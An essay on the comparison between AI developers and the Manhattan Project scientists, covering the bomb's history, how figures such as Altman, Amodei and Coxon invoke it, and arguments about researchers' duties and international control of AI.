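# Comparing AI developers with the scientists of the atomic bomb: responsibility, accountability and what the comparison is used to demand

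## The comparison and how it entered the AI debate

The Manhattan Project was the programme through which the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. People who build, criticise or regulate artificial intelligence often liken AI developers to the physicists, chemists and engineers who worked on the project. The wartime comparison is the claim that AI developers are in the position those scientists were in, along with any duty or policy a speaker draws from it. Some speakers conclude that researchers have a special duty to warn the public, others that governments must restrain AI or build it themselves, and others that AI companies must change from within. A fair number of people think the comparison misleads everyone who uses it.

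### The Manhattan Project in dates

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, a much lighter element, among the products. Lise Meitner, who had fled Germany that year, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, and they named the process fission. Each split releases energy and neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had imagined such a reaction five years earlier. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might turn it into a weapon. Mecklin (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, notes that many of the leading physicists who later built the American bomb had fled the Third Reich and knew that Werner Heisenberg and other able colleagues had stayed.

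The American effort remained small until 1942, when the US Army took charge. General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, became the project's head that September. He chose J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, to direct the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed and assembled the bombs. The laboratory was a small part of the project, which employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak and cost about 2 billion in 1940s dollars. Most of the money went to the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, which produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Few of the workers there knew what they were making.

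Germany surrendered in May 1945, but work on the bomb continued. Early on 16 July the scientists set off the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test, in the New Mexico desert. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August, killing tens of thousands of people at once. Some of the scientists had argued against a surprise attack on a city, in the Franck Report and in a petition that Szilard organised.

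After the war Oppenheimer played the key role in drafting the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, which proposed placing atomic energy under the United Nations (Fortune, 2023). The Soviet Union rejected the version that American diplomats put forward. Other veterans of the project founded the *Bulletin* to educate the public. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the Army, refused to restore Oppenheimer's security clearance. His opposition to the far more powerful hydrogen bomb was a major reason.

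### How the comparison spread

Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, was using the comparison before the company existed. In 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk proposing a Manhattan Project for AI. According to 凤凰网's *美媒批OpenAI首席执行官奥尔特曼* (2026), a Chinese digest of American coverage, he planned to recruit about 50 of the best people in the field. Znews' *Điểm tương đồng giữa Sam Altman và ‘cha đẻ' của bom*, a Vietnamese profile, adds that when a *New York Times* editor asked him that year to recommend a favourite book, he picked *American Prometheus*, the biography of Oppenheimer.

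Altman returned to the subject in the summer of 2019, over dinner with the reporter Cade Metz, whose *New York Times* profile NZ Herald (2023) republished. Microsoft had just agreed to invest a billion dollars in OpenAI, which had fewer than 100 employees. Altman called the bomb effort a "project on the scale of OpenAI — the level of ambition we aspire to". He also paraphrased Oppenheimer, "Technology happens because it is possible," and mentioned that they share a birthday. At this point Altman took from the bomb project a model for gathering talent and a belief that the technology would arrive whoever built it. He worried aloud at the same dinner that AI might do terrible harm, but he did not present the atomic scientists as people who had worked out what to do about that.

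On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, said in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" and that this risk belongs with pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories. All three ran frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general models. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind those models, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories.

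The sentence ranks dangers and does not compare anyone to an atomic scientist. The wartime comparison came from the accompanying press release, in which Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists had before the bomb existed. That is an odd moment to choose, because those conversations took place largely in secret and many of them concerned how to get the bomb before Germany did. The release also cites Oppenheimer's calls for international coordination, which he made in the years after Hiroshima.

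Six weeks later the film director Christopher Nolan gave the comparison its catchphrase. On 15 July 2023, days before his film *Oppenheimer* opened, he joined a panel of physicists and historians in New York. He told the audience that when he talked to leading AI researchers, "they literally refer to this as their 'Oppenheimer moment'", according to Den of Geek's *We Are Living in an ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ Thanks to AI Development*. He named none of them, so the phrase reached the public only through his account of private conversations. When the moderator asked whether people in Silicon Valley were really discussing Oppenheimer's lessons, Nolan said "they say that they do", and laughed. He wanted them to take a lesson about accountability, that people must answer for what they do with their tools and must not blame an AI system as if it were a separate party. Nolan also said he was not claiming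 that the story gave easy answers, only that it could serve as a cautionary tale, as Weiss reports in *AI Innovators Are in the Middle of Their Own “Oppenheimer Moment”*. Later users of the phrase tend to omit this caveat.

Within weeks, writers had interpreted the phrase in several ways. In *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, an *Atlantic* essay of 22 July, Hansen (2023) argued that AI developers should follow the nuclear experts who had demanded limits on the bomb. By contrast, according to Project Ploughshares' *AI’s Oppenheimer moment?*, Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software firm Palantir, used a *New York Times* article to urge researchers in the United States and allied countries to develop AI weapons to keep ahead of China. Altman complained on Twitter that the film had missed its chance to make children want to be physicists. An essayist for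 the venture capital firm a16z saw the film and was not convinced that the tragedy lay in President Harry Truman having the bomb at his disposal. By 25 September, *New York* magazine was presenting Altman himself as Oppenheimer's successor in a profile by Weil (2023), *The Oppenheimer of Our Age*, which pointed out that he was hastening a technology he said could destroy civilisation.

Meanwhile, people in the field were reading Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, a 900-page history from 1986 that became their standard source. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast popular with AI researchers, interviewed Rhodes before the film came out and spent part of the conversation on AI and the Manhattan Project. In August 2023, *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, a post on the computer-science blog Windows on Theory, concluded from the book that people will apparently build any weapon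 that can be built, even one whose only use is self-destruction.

Rhodes's book has become essential reading at Anthropic, according to The Information. Amodei counts it among his favourites and has said that he identifies with Szilard. The staff book club ordered 100 copies, and Rhodes spoke to its members in San Francisco in late 2025. He told them that the rise of AI had given him a sense of déjà vu, because people greet every new technology with the fear that the world is ending. Preachers in seventeenth-century Britain called coal "the devil's excrement", and in his view societies slowly develop the laws and customs they need to live with each invention. Amodei, however, puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Rhodes's authority on the bomb does not settle which of them is right about AI, but he is the historian that people making the comparison favour most,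 and he does not endorse its most pessimistic use.

The comparison was widely made again in 2026, with less goodwill. In January, *New York* magazine reposted its Altman profile on Instagram, and a Greek report, ΤΟ ΒΗΜΑ's *Είναι ο Σαμ Αλτμαν ο Οπενχάιμερ της εποχής μας;* (2026), quoted readers who rejected the comparison, including one who wrote that Oppenheimer had at least had moral reservations about the use of his inventions. Altman has done little to discourage the comparison. He keeps a rod of depleted uranium in his office, and in Forbes Croatia's *U uredu čuva šipku uranija i brončani mač* he marvels at how few decades separated the physics from the bomb.

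The largest burst of these comparisons followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September, when he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune (2026) judged that even Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 had not had quite the same effect. That week Nautilus wrote that AI scientists seemed to be having "their own Oppenheimer moment". At the end of the month Cho Hyun-suk, an editor at the South Korean newspaper *JoongAng Ilbo*, opened a column with a scene from Nolan's film, then asked who will bear responsibility when AI causes an accident. Some writers used the comparison sceptically that year. *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, in The New Republic, described the Manhattan Project as instructive "as a warning rather than a parallel".

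Peggy Noonan went further in a *Wall Street Journal* column of 8 October, *Sam Altman Is No Oppenheimer*, which Mint reprinted. She called the two projects "polar opposites" because the US government started and oversaw the bomb, while private firms started, funded and carried out the work on AI. An interview Altman had given *Vanity Fair* that week prompted the column. When told that if this was the Manhattan Project then he was Oppenheimer, Altman replied that he did not want to show "false modesty" but that AI had been "a collective effort". A week later 凤凰网 summarised Noonan's argument for readers in China.

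### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy carries a judgement from a case people know to one they are still arguing about. The known case is the source, here the Manhattan Project. The new case is the target, here the development of advanced AI. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. In the source case, features A and B held, and conclusion C was right.
2. Features A and B also hold in the target case.
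3. So C is probably right in the target case too.

There is an unstated premise, and it bears most of the weight. A and B have to be the features that made C right in the source case. Otherwise the match is decoration: a chief executive who shares Oppenheimer's birthday inherits no duties from him. This gives a test for any use of the wartime comparison. *Does the conclusion depend on features that both cases share?*

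People might draw two conclusions from the same history. The first is that those who see a danger early should warn others. This depends on early knowledge, which the atomic scientists had and AI researchers plausibly have too, so it has a fair chance of applying to AI. The second is that the US government could take control of AI as easily as it kept control of atomic energy after 1945. But the government already owned the atomic plants and material and employed the people, whereas private companies own frontier AI. The history therefore doesn't support the second conclusion, though it may still be true for other reasons.

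A difference that may break an argument in this way is called a disanalogy, and whether it does depends on the argument's conclusion. Windows on Theory describes the bomb as "purely a device of death", a description that doesn't fit a chatbot. That difference matters a great deal to an argument for banning AI outright, but hardly at all to an argument for telling the public what could go wrong. Some differences even strengthen the case against AI developers. Noonan observes that the makers of the bomb were trying to end a world war, with perhaps millions of casualties still to come, and that AI companies face no such emergency pushing them to race. If she is right, AI developers lack an excuse that was available to the atomic scientists.

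### One history, several castings

Much of the disagreement begins with the choice of which historical figures or institutions to compare AI developers with. An individual can be compared with a dissenter such as Szilard, a director such as Oppenheimer, or Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its attempt at a bomb. A company can be compared with the laboratory or with the state that gave the laboratory its orders. The table separates two demands on governments that speakers often treat as one. *Government control* means action that limits, licenses, inspects or slows AI development. In a *government project*, the state funds, directs or owns the building of AI.

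| Casting | What happened in the 1940s | Demand it supports now | A use or a close fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher as Szilard | He pressed for the project in 1939 and organised a petition against the bomb's use in 1945 | Stay close to the work and campaign for its control | Amodei, as The Information reports |
| Researcher as Oppenheimer, 1943–45 | He gathered the talent and delivered a working bomb | Build, since the technology will come anyway | Altman in 2019, as NZ Herald reports |
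| Researcher as Oppenheimer, 1946 | He helped draft a plan for control by the United Nations | Government control by treaty | The press release of the Center for AI Safety |
| Researcher as Rotblat | He left when the reason for the work had gone | Resign | Coxon's departure from Anthropic, in part |
| Company as the laboratory | Los Alamos worked for the Army, which owned the result | Put the companies under the state, perhaps in a government project | Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI under the state |
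| Company as the state | Truman and his advisers decided whether to use the bomb | Check the company's leaders, through government control or company reform | An OpenAI chief scientist's fear, which Noonan quotes, of Altman's "finger on the button" |
| Country as the wartime United States | It raced a rival that it believed to be close | Build AI weapons first | Karp, as Project Ploughshares report |

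In two rows of the table, the same man makes opposing demands a few years apart. This supports Nolan's remark to Mecklin that Oppenheimer is "the ultimate Rorschach test". The table also shows how loosely people use the phrase "Oppenheimer moment". Nautilus applied it to researchers who were speaking out before any catastrophe, while noting in the same article that Oppenheimer did not oppose the bomb's use until after the attacks on Japan. Coxon's resignation looks more like Rotblat's, although Rotblat kept quiet about his reasons for decades.

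Nearly all these comparisons leave out Groves. Metz calls Oppenheimer the leader of the Manhattan Project and Noonan calls him its director, but he ran one laboratory under General Groves, who answered to the Secretary of War and the President. Leaving Groves out makes it easy to compare a chief executive to Oppenheimer, because both then appear to be in charge. Altman can decide what his company builds and when to release it, subject to his board and the law, while Oppenheimer never had those powers over the project.

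Amodei's choice of Szilard has the same problem. After 1942 Szilard had no authority to stop anything. Groves distrusted him, and by 1945 a petition was close to the most he could do. The head of a frontier AI company can also halt his own firm's work, so a duty that Szilard met by warning his superiors may require much more of Amodei.

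## The view that AI researchers inherit the atomic scientists' duties

On 30 August 1945, three weeks after the bombing of Nagasaki, scientists at the bomb laboratory founded the Association of Los Alamos Scientists. Its members believed that their "special knowledge" gave them, in certain spheres, "special political and social responsibilities beyond their obligations as individual citizens". The view that AI researchers have inherited the atomic scientists' duties relies on some version of that claim.

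The association's plans for meeting those responsibilities were modest. It would keep its members informed and give them a forum to speak to the public with authority, and it campaigned mainly for international control of atomic energy. Its programme did not require members to stop designing bombs. The words "in certain spheres" also limited those responsibilities. A physicist could judge better than a senator how soon another country might build a bomb, but had no special knowledge of how to negotiate with Moscow.

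### From special knowledge to special duty

Hansen applies the idea to AI: people who bring revolutionary technologies into the world have both the expertise and the moral responsibility to help society deal with the dangers. An opinion article of 4 December, Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), instead bases the responsibility on power, on the "considerable influence and agency" that scientists possess. Put together, the special-knowledge argument runs like this:

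1. People who build a technology can see what harm it may do earlier than others can.
2. When they warn of that harm, officials and the public have good reason to believe them.
3. Their skills are scarce, so it matters whether they offer or withhold their work.
4. Someone who can do more than others to prevent a grave harm, at a bearable cost, owes more than others do.
5. So the builders owe more than ordinary citizens.

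The moral principle in step 4 is familiar. If a passenger collapses on a train, a doctor in the carriage owes him more than the other passengers do, because she can do more for him. She would have this duty even if no doctor had ever helped a stranger before. Similarly, the argument about AI researchers could hold even if the Manhattan Project had never happened. The atomic scientists are examples of experts who acted on such a duty.

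One part of the argument can also hold when another fails. How easily a company could replace a researcher matters if her supposed duty is to withhold her labour. But even if the company could replace her tomorrow, she still has her knowledge and may still owe the public a warning.

### Warning, organising, refusing and leaving

Hansen bases the duty to warn on Szilard and Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt, calling it the nuclear age's "first great act of scientific responsibility". The letter is an awkward model because the American government responded by building a bomb. An AI researcher who followed Szilard's example closely would warn the White House about China and ask for money, which is close to what Karp has urged.

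The duty to organise has better precedents. By 1943 the main work on the bomb had moved away from the University of Chicago, and the physicists who remained there had time to argue about what should happen next. They wanted to show Japan the bomb's power before anyone used it on a city, and to design international institutions to govern the technology. After the war they lectured, founded associations and helped win support for the Atomic Energy Act, which set up the Atomic Energy Commission. Hansen wants AI developers to do the same, because companies now privately make the kind of decisions that the Chicago scientists thought the public should make. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research group, agrees that warnings "are not enough", but it asks researchers themselves only to reflect on how to develop AI responsibly.

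The duties to refuse and to leave come from Y Cooper, a mathematician who studies how AI models learn. In Scientific American's *This Year’s Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, published in December 2024, Cooper holds up Lise Meitner, who turned down an invitation to join the project with the words "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" Cooper's modern counterpart is Meredith Whittaker, who in 2018 voiced Google workers' objections to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI to help drones with surveillance and targeting. Google dropped the contract under pressure from its staff. But Whittaker was already an employee and she acted with colleagues, so her case has more in common with the Chicago physicists than with Meitner. (Palantir later took up work on Maven, which is a reminder of how short-lived the effect of a refusal can be.)

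Cooper's examples of leaving are Rotblat, Ed Newton-Rex of Stability AI and Suchir Balaji of OpenAI. Newton-Rex and Balaji resigned because their employers trained models on copyrighted work without paying for it. Their complaint is serious but has little to do with foreseeing a catastrophe, which suggests that Cooper has in mind a general duty not to take part in wrongdoing.

These duties can conflict. Meitner took no part in building the bomb, so she learned nothing about it that she could have told the public. Someone who resigns keeps her knowledge, but it goes out of date, and in AI this happens within months.

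### Rotblat's departure and the scientists' oath

Joseph Rotblat was working in Liverpool when Germany invaded Poland in 1939. His wife was still in Poland, and he never saw her again. She died in the Holocaust. He had already realised what fission might make possible, and his first reaction, quoted in The Independent, was to put it out of his mind, "like a person trying to ignore the first symptoms of a fatal disease". He gradually persuaded himself that the Allies needed a bomb to threaten retaliation if Hitler had one. He never imagined that they should use it, even against Germany. In 1944 he followed his mentor, James Chadwick, to Los Alamos.

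Rotblat (1985) told the story in the *Bulletin* four decades later. *Leaving the bomb project* called the work "a traumatic experience". In March 1944 he heard an American general remark that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, which he described as "a disagreeable shock" in an extract from the memoir, *Rotblat Account*. He stayed for another nine months. He explained, in words quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, that he couldn't be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut. He left shortly before Christmas, once he learned that they had long since given up.

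The summary of a Rotblat interview at Digital Commonwealth, an online archive, gives a slightly different reason for leaving, which is that he had worked out that the bomb would not be ready before the war in Europe ended. Either fact would have removed his reason for being there. Many of the colleagues who stayed could have worked out the second for themselves.

American security officers tried to stop Rotblat from leaving. According to Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009), they showed Chadwick a thick dossier that accused Rotblat of being a spy, and his belongings disappeared on the train home. They also forbade him to tell his fellow scientists why he was going. He therefore warned nobody at the time, and the work went on without him. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, describes him as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. His influence came later, through the Pugwash Conferences,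 which he helped to found in 1957 to bring scientists together against nuclear weapons. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Cooper admires Rotblat for leaving, but Rotblat's career is at least as good an example of organising as of leaving.

In his Nobel lecture, Rotblat proposed an oath for scientists modelled on the Hippocratic oath, an idea the philosopher Karl Popper had raised in 1968. He later endorsed a pledge by the Student Pugwash Group, which includes the line "I will not use my education for any purpose intended to harm human beings". Almost everyone at a frontier AI company could sign that in good conscience, because the harm they fear is unintended. The pledge also commits the signatory to consider the ethical implications of her work before acting, which is more relevant to AI, but she alone judges whether she has done so.

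When the American Association for the Advancement of Science held a meeting on such oaths in 2000, critics objected that swearing one would make scientists look good without changing what they did, and that opponents of a field could use an oath to suppress research. Rotblat called it immoral for scientists to think their only obligation was to publish their results and let the public worry about the uses.

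### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27, British, and had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He did this work first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his whole thread on X.

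Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and explained why people who believe this keep building it. He wrote that many at OpenAI have not taken in what is at stake. People at Anthropic understand it well, he wrote, but think no one else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk". He called this a gamble "that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", and thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. Although he left, he did not tell other researchers to quit. He asked whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or use the moment "to call for different conditions".

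Unlike most whistleblowers, he was also making a forecast. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

Several people still at the company backed him. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, a safety researcher there, called the account "broadly accurate". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making models do what their makers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Nautilus collected other reactions. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, put the chance of everyone dying as a result of superintelligence at about 50 per cent, mostly because of actions taken in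 the next few to ten years. Drake Thomas, who works on risk at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival.

These numbers are all personal judgements, and they measure different things. Hubinger dates the deaths, Irving dates the actions that lead to them, and Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent, which Lichtenberg cites, is for a catastrophe caused by AI. Irving doesn't expect his estimate to fall below 10 per cent or rise above 90 until the outcome is known. This weakens the claim that builders can foresee the harm, at least if foreseeing means knowing how likely it is. Hubinger's additional statement that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" is more reliable, because the head of alignment is well placed to know whether such a plan exists. The public also has good reason to want to hear it from him.

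Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) treats the warnings as self-flattery that may also attract investors by implying that the company's technology is powerful. This criticism doesn't fit Coxon well in the case of Anthropic, because he left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, but he kept his shares in OpenAI.

Expertise does not seem to explain how widely Coxon's warning spread either. His post drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike, a much more senior researcher, made a very similar complaint when he left OpenAI in 2024, and 6.1 million people saw it. Lichtenberg points out that repetition alone can make a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true.

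At Stanford on 9 November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked Coxon why he had kept his OpenAI shares. Coxon replied "I like money, bro" and agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. After days of ridicule, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

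On 13 November Coxon wrote that a chart from Anthropic's presentation to investors was a major factor in his leaving. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026) describes a rising line for the company's "compute multiplier" in pretraining. A multiplier of four means that the company can train the same model with a quarter of the computing power. Coxon read the line as evidence that progress was speeding up. But the vertical axis had no figures, and according to a footnote, the points were approximate and illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT said the footnote left the chart with no content, while a former Anthropic employee took it for routine legal wording. Coxon could perhaps have settled the matter, but he said that although he wished he could discuss the absolute figures, he would keep to his confidentiality agreement. Los Alamos stopped Rotblat from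 discussing his reasons for leaving, whereas Coxon could make his reasons public but not the figures others would need to check them.

### Responsibility when thousands contribute

Philosophers have tried to explain what scientists owe without appealing to the bomb. Heather Douglas, in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), starts from everyone's duty not to be reckless or negligent. Recklessness means knowingly running an unreasonable risk, and negligence means failing to foresee what a reasonable person in the same position would foresee. The value of knowledge doesn't exempt scientists from these duties. They could let someone else weigh the consequences, but only if that person followed the research closely enough to step in, and most scientists would hate the loss of freedom. On Douglas's account, an AI researcher has the same duties as anyone else, but they require more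 of her because she can foresee more. This claim is more modest and easier to defend than the one made at Los Alamos.

John Forge, in *The Responsible Scientist* (2008), also holds scientists responsible for harm they should have foreseen, even if they never intended it. He treats avoiding harm as a moral requirement and preventing it by other means as morally encouraged. The Los Alamos association had the opposite priorities. It was eager to inform the public but did not demand that its members refuse weapons work.

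Both accounts work best when we can trace how a person's actions led to an outcome. In a large organisation, thousands of people contribute and nobody seems to decide. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. Writing about government officials, he wanted to judge each person by what they contributed, knew and could have done, rather than blame only the person at the top or everyone collectively.

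The Manhattan Project shows why that is fairer. A machine operator at Oak Ridge, unlike a physicist at Los Alamos, did not know what her work was for. At a frontier AI company, one group makes pretraining cheaper, another trains the model to carry out tasks, others test it, and executives decide whether to release it. Each can say the next is responsible. But unlike the Oak Ridge operator, hardly any of the researchers can say they don't know what their work is for, least of all after reading their colleagues' estimates of the risk of extinction. Altman has also described AI as the achievement of "a relatively small number of brilliant scientists and engineers", in the interview quoted in Mint. If he is right, fewer people are responsible than the division of work suggests.

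### If someone else would do the job

A researcher who accepts all of this may still make the replacement argument: her leaving would change nothing, because the company would hire someone else, perhaps someone less careful. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Coxon accepted that his exit would not slow the race, but the thread Revkin reproduces does not include this admission.

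In a simple example with invented numbers, ten equally good researchers have a task that would take them 300 days together, or 3,000 days of individual work. One of them resigns at the start.

- *The company refills the post after 30 days with someone just as good.* The team loses 30 days of individual work and finishes on day 303.
- *The company never refills the post.* The nine who remain finish on about day 333.

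Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the model has a dangerous flaw that only the person in this post might notice. The researcher who resigned would have caught it 40 per cent of the time, and her less careful successor would catch it 20 per cent of the time. The chance that a flaw gets through therefore rises from 3 to 4 per cent. Her resignation has caused a three-day delay and added one percentage point of risk. To do more good than harm, it must reduce the danger in some other way, for instance through a public warning that leads the company or a government to take more care.

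The effect of a researcher leaving depends heavily on what she was doing. If she worked on making training faster and had little chance of noticing flaws, her leaving barely reduces safety and delays the work by between three days and a month. That was roughly Coxon's position. Hubinger's is different, because a less able successor in alignment work could do real damage. So a safety researcher who stays has a better excuse in the replacement argument than most of her colleagues do.

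When a researcher resigns, the field usually loses some skill even if her company replaces her, though less than the company first lost. Her successor probably comes from another company, which must then fill that post. Eventually a job goes to a weaker candidate or stays empty. A researcher who negotiates her pay on the grounds that her talent is rare also can't easily claim, when asked to resign, that many others could do her job.

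Bernard Williams raised a different objection in 1973 with the story of George, a chemist who needs work and has the chance of a job in a laboratory for chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he declines, a more zealous man will take the post and pursue the research faster. A person who counts only consequences should tell George to accept. Williams thought this ignored George's special responsibility for what he himself does, and treated him merely as a means of keeping the other man out. Many people share that intuition about weapons. It has less force when the possible outcome is human extinction, since someone who kept her integrity by making extinction likelier would have little reason to be proud. Thomas's remark about his equity suggests that he, at least, judges his choices by their effect on the odds.

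The replacement argument is weakest when many people could act together. If ten researchers each reason that the company would replace them if they left, all ten stay, although the company could not quickly replace ten at once. The reasoning that excuses each of them for staying is therefore also a reason to organise, as more than 1,100 employees of AI companies did when they signed a joint letter in July 2026.

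### Whether staying inside does more

At Stanford, Coxon said he was not sure he had been right to resign, since he might have had more impact "by staying and doing safety research", and he did not rule out going back. His reasoning supports moving to safety research within the company, but not remaining in pretraining. Ten days later, at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, he told AFP that there was not enough time for safety research and that only political action would slow the companies down.

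Insiders can warn of danger. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's top scientist, warned a day before Coxon's thread that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI, and he kept his job. Staff can also win changes that outsiders can't. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) credits Anthropic with bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

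Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left about three months before publishing the letter on 26 November, partly out of doubt that the company made the world better off. Zarkesh's main worry in the letter is that staying distorts a person's judgement. Employees who believe that Anthropic is more responsible than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and they can use that reason to justify one compromise after another. They also have a motive to go on thinking badly of OpenAI and China, because a kinder view would undermine their reason for racing. Zarkesh recognised the extent of this "motivated reasoning" only after leaving. Coxon similarly told Axios that there was at times "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI in February 2026 over its plans for advertising, had also joined in the hope of helping from within. She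 says in Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* that she came to realise the company had stopped asking the questions she had joined to answer.

People who resigned have their own reasons to believe they were right, so their testimony about bias also deserves some skepticism. But money is mostly a source of bias for those who stayed. Boursorama's *Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) reports that most of Coxon's former colleagues had just become multimillionaires when Anthropic's shares began trading.

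One safeguard is to decide in advance what would make staying wrong. Rotblat had such a condition, since he had joined to deter a German bomb and could tell when that reason no longer applied. A researcher who joins a company to make it safer could write down which broken promises or skipped tests would end her reason for staying, and show the list to a friend outside the company. Being willing to leave may also make her more effective while she stays. Coxon said at Stanford that the companies talk about slowing down only to prevent a "mass exodus" of employees. If that is true, the staff who remain have more power over their employers than Coxon now does.

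## The view that governments must take charge

The main reason for wanting governments involved is that no researcher or chief executive can make a competitor stop, let alone another country. A researcher can warn, organise or quit, and a chief executive can halt one firm. Six weeks before he announced his resignation, Jacob Coxon signed a letter asking the US government to help find ways of slowing AI down. Dario Amodei, the head of the company he was about to leave, signed it too.

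People who use the atomic bomb comparison to argue for state action want different things. Some cite 1946, when American officials and scientists proposed putting the dangerous parts of atomic energy under an international authority, and want government control of AI. Others cite 1942, when the Army took over the work on the bomb, and want a government AI project.

### "One World or None"

Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, Freda Kirchwey, who edited the American magazine *The Nation*, published an editorial titled "One World or None". She thought humanity would eventually destroy itself unless an international body with real power took charge of the bomb. In 1946 a collection of essays with the same title, by Einstein, Oppenheimer, the columnist Walter Lippmann and others, became a bestseller and was then adapted into a frightening short film.

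The slogan stands for the argument that other countries will learn to make the weapon and none can defend itself against it, so each is safe only if a common authority keeps the weapon from all of them. The same reasoning applies to AI for anyone who thinks a sufficiently advanced system could kill everyone, whoever builds it. But the slogan leaves open whom the authority would answer to and what it could do inside a country that refused to admit it. J. D. Bernal, an Irish physicist and a Communist, addressed the first question in the magazine a few weeks later. He rejected Truman's idea that the US government should be "trustees of this new force" and thought all of humanity had to be in control.

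The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* recounts how the magazine's own hopes soon faded. By October 1945 its editors thought world government was unfeasible for the moment, partly because the bomb had worsened relations between the West and the Soviet Union. They thought governments on both sides worried more about each other than about a nuclear catastrophe that still seemed remote.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

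In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, asked five consultants for a plan to put atomic energy under international control. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority in Tennessee, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer taught the others the physics they needed. They finished the plan in March.

The consultants began by rejecting the obvious idea, which was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to check. A country that wants nuclear power and a country that wants a bomb both mine uranium, and both may enrich it or make plutonium. If governments kept their own plants, an inspector would have to judge what they intended to do with the output. A government could also throw the inspectors out and convert its plants within a short time. So the consultants divided the work by how dangerous it was:

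1. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium.
2. Only the authority could enrich uranium, produce plutonium in quantity or do research on atomic explosives.
3. Countries and companies could do safer work under licence, such as running small research reactors or using radioactive isotopes in medicine.
4. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no government could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own soil.

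This greatly simplified inspection. Anyone else who built an enrichment plant would break the agreement, so nobody would need to prove what the plant was for. The report set no punishments, but if a government seized the plants within its borders, the others would know and would have time to respond before it had many bombs. The consultants were too hopeful about "denaturing" nuclear fuel to make it hard to use in a weapon, but their main idea didn't depend on this method.

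### How the Baruch Plan changed it

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the proposal to the United Nations. Baruch kept the international authority but insisted on swift punishment for violators and on ending the great powers' right to veto it in the Security Council. Acheson thought this pointless, since punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules. Baruch also spelled out that the United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had only once the controls and punishments were working.

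He presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months, then discuss controls. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time. While the talks continued that July, the US Navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

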